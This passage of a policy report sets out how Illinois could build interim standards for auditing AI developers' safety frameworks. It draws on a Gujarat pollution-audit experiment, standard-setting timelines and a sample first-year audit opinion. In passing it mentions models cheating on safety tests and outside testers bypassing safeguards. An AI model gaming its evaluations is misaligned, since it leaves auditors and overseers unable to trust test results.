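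But the plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the result as "largely corrupted". Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The paper concludes that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

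#### The experiment

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 plants in their sample that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and changed how audits worked there in 2009 and 2010:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
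- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places again for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

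The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of these plants, without using the results to judge or pay the auditors.

#### The results

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). In the back-checks, 59 per cent of readings were above the limit. Auditors had put 73 per cent of their readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

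The new system made a false report of compliance about 80 per cent less likely. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. The researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction in pollution at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their qualifications and written procedures were the same under both, which is strong evidence that incentives made the difference. But some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39 per cent of their particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

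Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the measurements, and higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor.

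The team also tested more frequent government inspections. According to its companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), inspections rose from roughly two to four per plant each year. More plants received citations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Simply sending more officials to AI developers might do little to change their behavior for the same reason.

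#### What carries over to AI

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed fee. The reform has therefore run as a routine administrative process as well as an experiment, but J-PAL does not give results for the statewide version.

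An Illinois version would have far fewer audits. Checking 20 per cent of five audits a year would mean checking one, so rechecking part of every audit would make more sense. The standard-setter could also pick auditors at random from firms without a conflict of interest, though excluding firms with large consulting deals might leave few to choose from.

The bigger difference is that a second engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument for measuring whether an AI safeguard was "adequate". A second auditor can check whether a safety test took place on a given date and what the score was. Back-checks would therefore make AI auditors more honest about such facts, but they wouldn't establish whether a safeguard was adequate.

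Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity and water, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits in the year before the study. Plants therefore had good reason to clean up once the regulator was getting accurate readings. The Illinois penalties are a much weaker deterrent for a frontier developer.

### Inspecting the auditors' files

For AI audits, the nearest equivalent of a back-check is for an inspector to read the auditor's working papers and repeat some of the checks. An auditor who accepted a memo as proof of a test would then risk being asked for the raw results. The inspector also needs the power to impose consequences, such as suspending the auditor or ordering a new audit.

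Developers will probably resist inspection on security grounds, because it would show their secrets to more people. They may also stop auditors from keeping copies, so a sensible compromise would be to keep the complete file under seal at the developer's premises, where inspectors could read it but the developer couldn't alter it.

Until a public inspector exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent reviews of auditors' work and publish the results. This could start without legislation, but reviewers would see only what developers and auditors chose to show them.

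### Drafts, pilots and expiry dates

The standard-setter should publish each draft, the comments on it and its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main comments. Public consultation takes months and gives companies a chance to weaken the rules, as New York City's experience suggests. But companies can also weaken rules in private negotiations, where outsiders find their influence harder to notice.

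Before adopting a standard, the body should test it on real records. Ideally, two audit teams would examine the same release decision separately and compare their conclusions. If they disagreed, the drafters would know which instruction to rewrite. A pilot would also show how long the work takes, which the METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI could not know in advance.

Pilots take up staff time, and developers may fear that a report of their failures would be used against them in court. In Illinois, 2027 would be a good year to run pilots because the duty to follow a framework doesn't start until 2028. But California law already requires large developers to implement their frameworks, so a pilot could uncover a violation of that law.

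#### Interim standards

The first version should be an interim standard that expires after about two rounds of audits, such as at the end of 2029. The accountants' list of standards stayed in their rulebook for 64 years, partly because nobody had to justify keeping it. An expiry date would force the standard-setter to review what had happened and either replace the standard or give reasons for renewing it.

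The old standard might lapse before the new one is ready, so the standard-setter could have the power to extend it once, for up to a year, if it publishes an explanation. Auditors would also be less willing to invest in a method that might soon change. The Business Software Alliance worries that official schemes could favour particular methods before the field has matured. An expiry date would partly address this concern by limiting how long an early choice can last.

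#### Revision

After the interim period, a yearly review would probably be frequent enough for most of the standard, but the parts on model testing need to be revised more quickly. Manheim and colleagues use ChatGPT as an example. In less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and added the ability to work with images, so an audit standard written for the original product would have been inadequate by the end of 2023.

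SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria "regularly", without setting an interval. A firmer rule would be better, such as giving the standard-setting body 60 days to answer an urgent question and publish the answer as binding until the next edition. Frequent changes would make it harder to compare reports from different years, so each report should identify the edition it used and describe any change that affected the result.

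### Recognition across states and countries

A developer shouldn't have to pay three auditors to inspect the same records for three governments. States' laws impose different duties, so each state could keep its own criteria while recognising the others' audit methods and qualification rules. An auditor would collect the evidence once and then write a separate conclusion for each law. This is another reason to put the criteria, audit methods and qualification rules in separate documents.

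SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies obtained for similar requirements elsewhere, provided that the audits also meet California's requirements. Demand for independent assessments may also come from Europe. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes situations in which developers need one. An evaluator's work on such an assessment could also become evidence in Illinois.

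If states accept one another's audits, developers may get theirs wherever the rules are loosest and use it everywhere. A state should therefore be able to inspect the files behind any audit it accepts and to stop recognising a foreign scheme that proves weak. The Business Software Alliance would go further and have governments follow international standards from the start. This would be more consistent, but it depends on those standards existing in time.

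### How long four kinds of body take

An international standard has the broadest backing but is slow to produce, partly because of the voting rules. At ISO, members first vote for three months on whether to start. A working group then drafts the text, and a committee of national members comments on it until they broadly agree. All national members then get three months to consult at home and vote on the draft, followed by two months for a final vote. To pass either of these two votes, the text needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The three votes alone take eight months, even if nobody disagrees.

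Work on ISO/IEC 42006 began in January 2023 and produced a draft that October, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2024). ISO/IEC cleared the draft for the final stage a year later, and ISO/IEC (2025) lists publication on 7 July 2025, about 29 months after work began. This was a fairly normal pace, since an older ISO planning guide allows up to two years for an accelerated project and three by default.

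| Route | Example | Time taken | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | ISO/IEC 42006 | About 29 months, from January 2023 to July 2025 | National bodies vote and consult at home; the final text costs 159 Swiss francs |
| PCAOB standard | Quality-control rules for audit firms | About 57 months, from a first consultation in December 2019 to SEC approval in September 2024 | Public drafts and comments; free text |
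| Government agency's guidance | NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* | About 18 months, from a request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023 | Anyone could comment on two drafts; free text |
| Industry body's rules | The accountants' new audit procedures of 1939 | About 5 months after the McKesson & Robbins fraud emerged | The profession decided; outsiders had no vote |

These are single examples with different starting points, and the industry case is very old. The PCAOB can also move much faster. It published a draft of its first internal-control standard in October 2003, and the SEC approved the final version about eight months later, in June 2004. Congress had already required that audit, while the quality-control rules replaced ones that firms were still using. A deadline seems to matter at least as much as the type of body that sets the standard, which is somewhat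 encouraging for supporters of the Illinois mandate.

Adopting a standard also takes time after it is published. *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), a notice from the European standards organisation CEN, shows that a public consultation on adopting the text in Europe ran until 10 October 2026, 15 months after ISO/IEC published it.

If ISO started a standard for auditing safety frameworks in January 2027 and again took 29 months, it would finish in June 2029, well after the first Illinois audits had begun. An agency could issue guidance by the end of 2027 only if it worked faster than NIST did on its framework. An industry body could most easily finish by then, but it would give developers and auditors the most control over the result. Illinois would do best to have accountants and evaluators write a joint draft, and a public agency run the consultation and make the final decisions.

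#### NIST's preliminary drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the slowest part of the international process. In its "Zero Drafts" project, which began in 2025, the agency gathers public comments, writes a preliminary text and hands it to a standards organisation to finish. Subjects include documenting AI models and data sets and testing AI systems.

Both subjects would help an auditor know what a complete test record looks like. But NIST is not writing rules for auditing a safety framework, and its texts are voluntary. An Illinois standard-setter could copy the useful parts without waiting for an international body to approve them.

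#### The United Kingdom's roadmap

The UK government has moved more cautiously on who may provide AI assurance. City AM reported in July 2025 that hundreds of British firms were offering it and that AI developers provided many of these services, which raised concerns about independence and quality. Certification would help customers tell good providers from bad ones.

In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance procedures and accrediting firms. It found certifying professionals the most promising, largely because the other two options depend on technical standards that are still immature. As groundwork for certifying professionals, it first asked a group of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and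 a framework of the skills needed for assurance work.

That order is reasonable for a country without a compulsory audit. Illinois has less time, and a voluntary code would not establish which auditors developers may hire in 2028. The state could still borrow the approach. It could provisionally approve auditors for two years based on their skills, independence and security, and postpone full licences until there is some experience to base an exam on.

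### Working back from 1 January 2028

The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, and California's designation criteria are due on or before that day. If work started in January 2027, a tight but possible schedule would look like this:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | Auditors and developers agree contracts based on the interim standard; California publishes its criteria |
| November 2027 | The responsible agency issues the interim standard |
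| September and October 2027 | Drafters revise the text to reflect the pilots and public comments |
| June to August 2027 | Two or more developers host pilot audits while the public comments on the draft |
| April and May 2027 | Drafters publish the audit method, independence rules and report format |
| January to March 2027 | Illinois chooses an agency to run the work; accountants and evaluators compile existing rules |

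Drafting would probably start before the legal authority was in place. Illinois legislators passed the original bill in late May, and an amendment passed at the same time of year would leave only seven months for drafting. The state's emergency management agency could begin with non-binding guidance, which the legislature could give legal force later. If the amendment failed, auditors would still have a public text to follow, and a court might treat it as evidence of best practice.

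The Act doesn't specify when the first audit must finish, so the drafters could leave the rules on writing the opinion until early 2028. Record-keeping rules are needed sooner, because an auditor can't recover raw test results in October if the developer didn't save them in January. The drafters should therefore publish a list of records to keep before they finish anything else, ideally by the middle of 2027.

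California and Illinois could also share much of the work on qualifications, since both states could use the same pilots to judge whether an applicant can do the job.

### What can be ready

The standard can specify the evidence an auditor must see for each release, such as the raw test results, the model version, the record of approval and any warnings from staff. It can require the auditor to examine every major release, because there will be few of them. It can also require the auditor to compare the tested model with the released one.

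**Documentation.** The auditor should record each check in enough detail for another auditor to repeat it. Accountants already know how to do this. The new part is keeping the records intact and available for inspection when the developer doesn't let them leave its premises.

**Independence.** The standard-setter can define "financial interest" and decide which consulting contracts, revenue-sharing deals and free computing credits disqualify an auditor. These decisions don't require new scientific research, though developers, evaluators and accounting firms will disagree about where to draw the lines.

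Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Illinois already requires some of this, and an interim standard could require the rest. The standard could also let the developer correct factual errors before publication and require the auditor to record every change the developer requests.

A standard for the **adequacy of safeguards** will not be ready by December 2027. Experts haven't agreed how long a safeguard should withstand a skilled attacker, how to interpret a test on which the model cheated, or how much risk is acceptable. A committee could set a number by then, but it would have little evidence for it, and developers might design their safeguards only to meet that number.

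The standard-setter can still make adequacy easier to judge later by requiring developers to state their thresholds as numbers, name the tests they use and explain their choices. After a few years, researchers could compare those choices with the attacks and failures that followed.

### What a first-year audit could conclude

Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments. Thirty are precise enough to check, and the other ten use words such as "adequate" or "appropriate". The auditor finds that the developer kept 29 of the 30 and broke one by releasing a model before an outside test had finished.

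For the 30 precise commitments, the auditor could responsibly give reasonable assurance, describe the breach and explain whether it was material. For each vague commitment, the auditor could report how the developer interpreted it, whether the developer had adopted that interpretation before making the decision, and whether it acted accordingly. If an outside tester had bypassed a safeguard, the report should include that, even if the developer's committee considered the safeguard good enough.

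The auditor shouldn't give an opinion on whether the safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. The auditor could report on internal controls by saying whether the release process was well designed and whether staff followed it for the year's releases, but those releases would be too few to show that the process is reliable.

The Act also requires an overall statement on whether the developer "substantially complied". Readers might mistake a bare "yes" for a verdict on safety, so the auditor should state the limits of that finding in the same paragraph, including the ten commitments that nobody could fully check. The attorney general's office could help by announcing before 2028 that it will accept such a qualified statement. Otherwise, auditors may feel pressure to sound more certain than they are.

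The number of commitments that auditors can't check may be one of the most useful results of the first year. If one developer has ten and another has 25, the legislature will know where minimum criteria are most needed, and customers can ask the second developer why its commitments are so hard to check.
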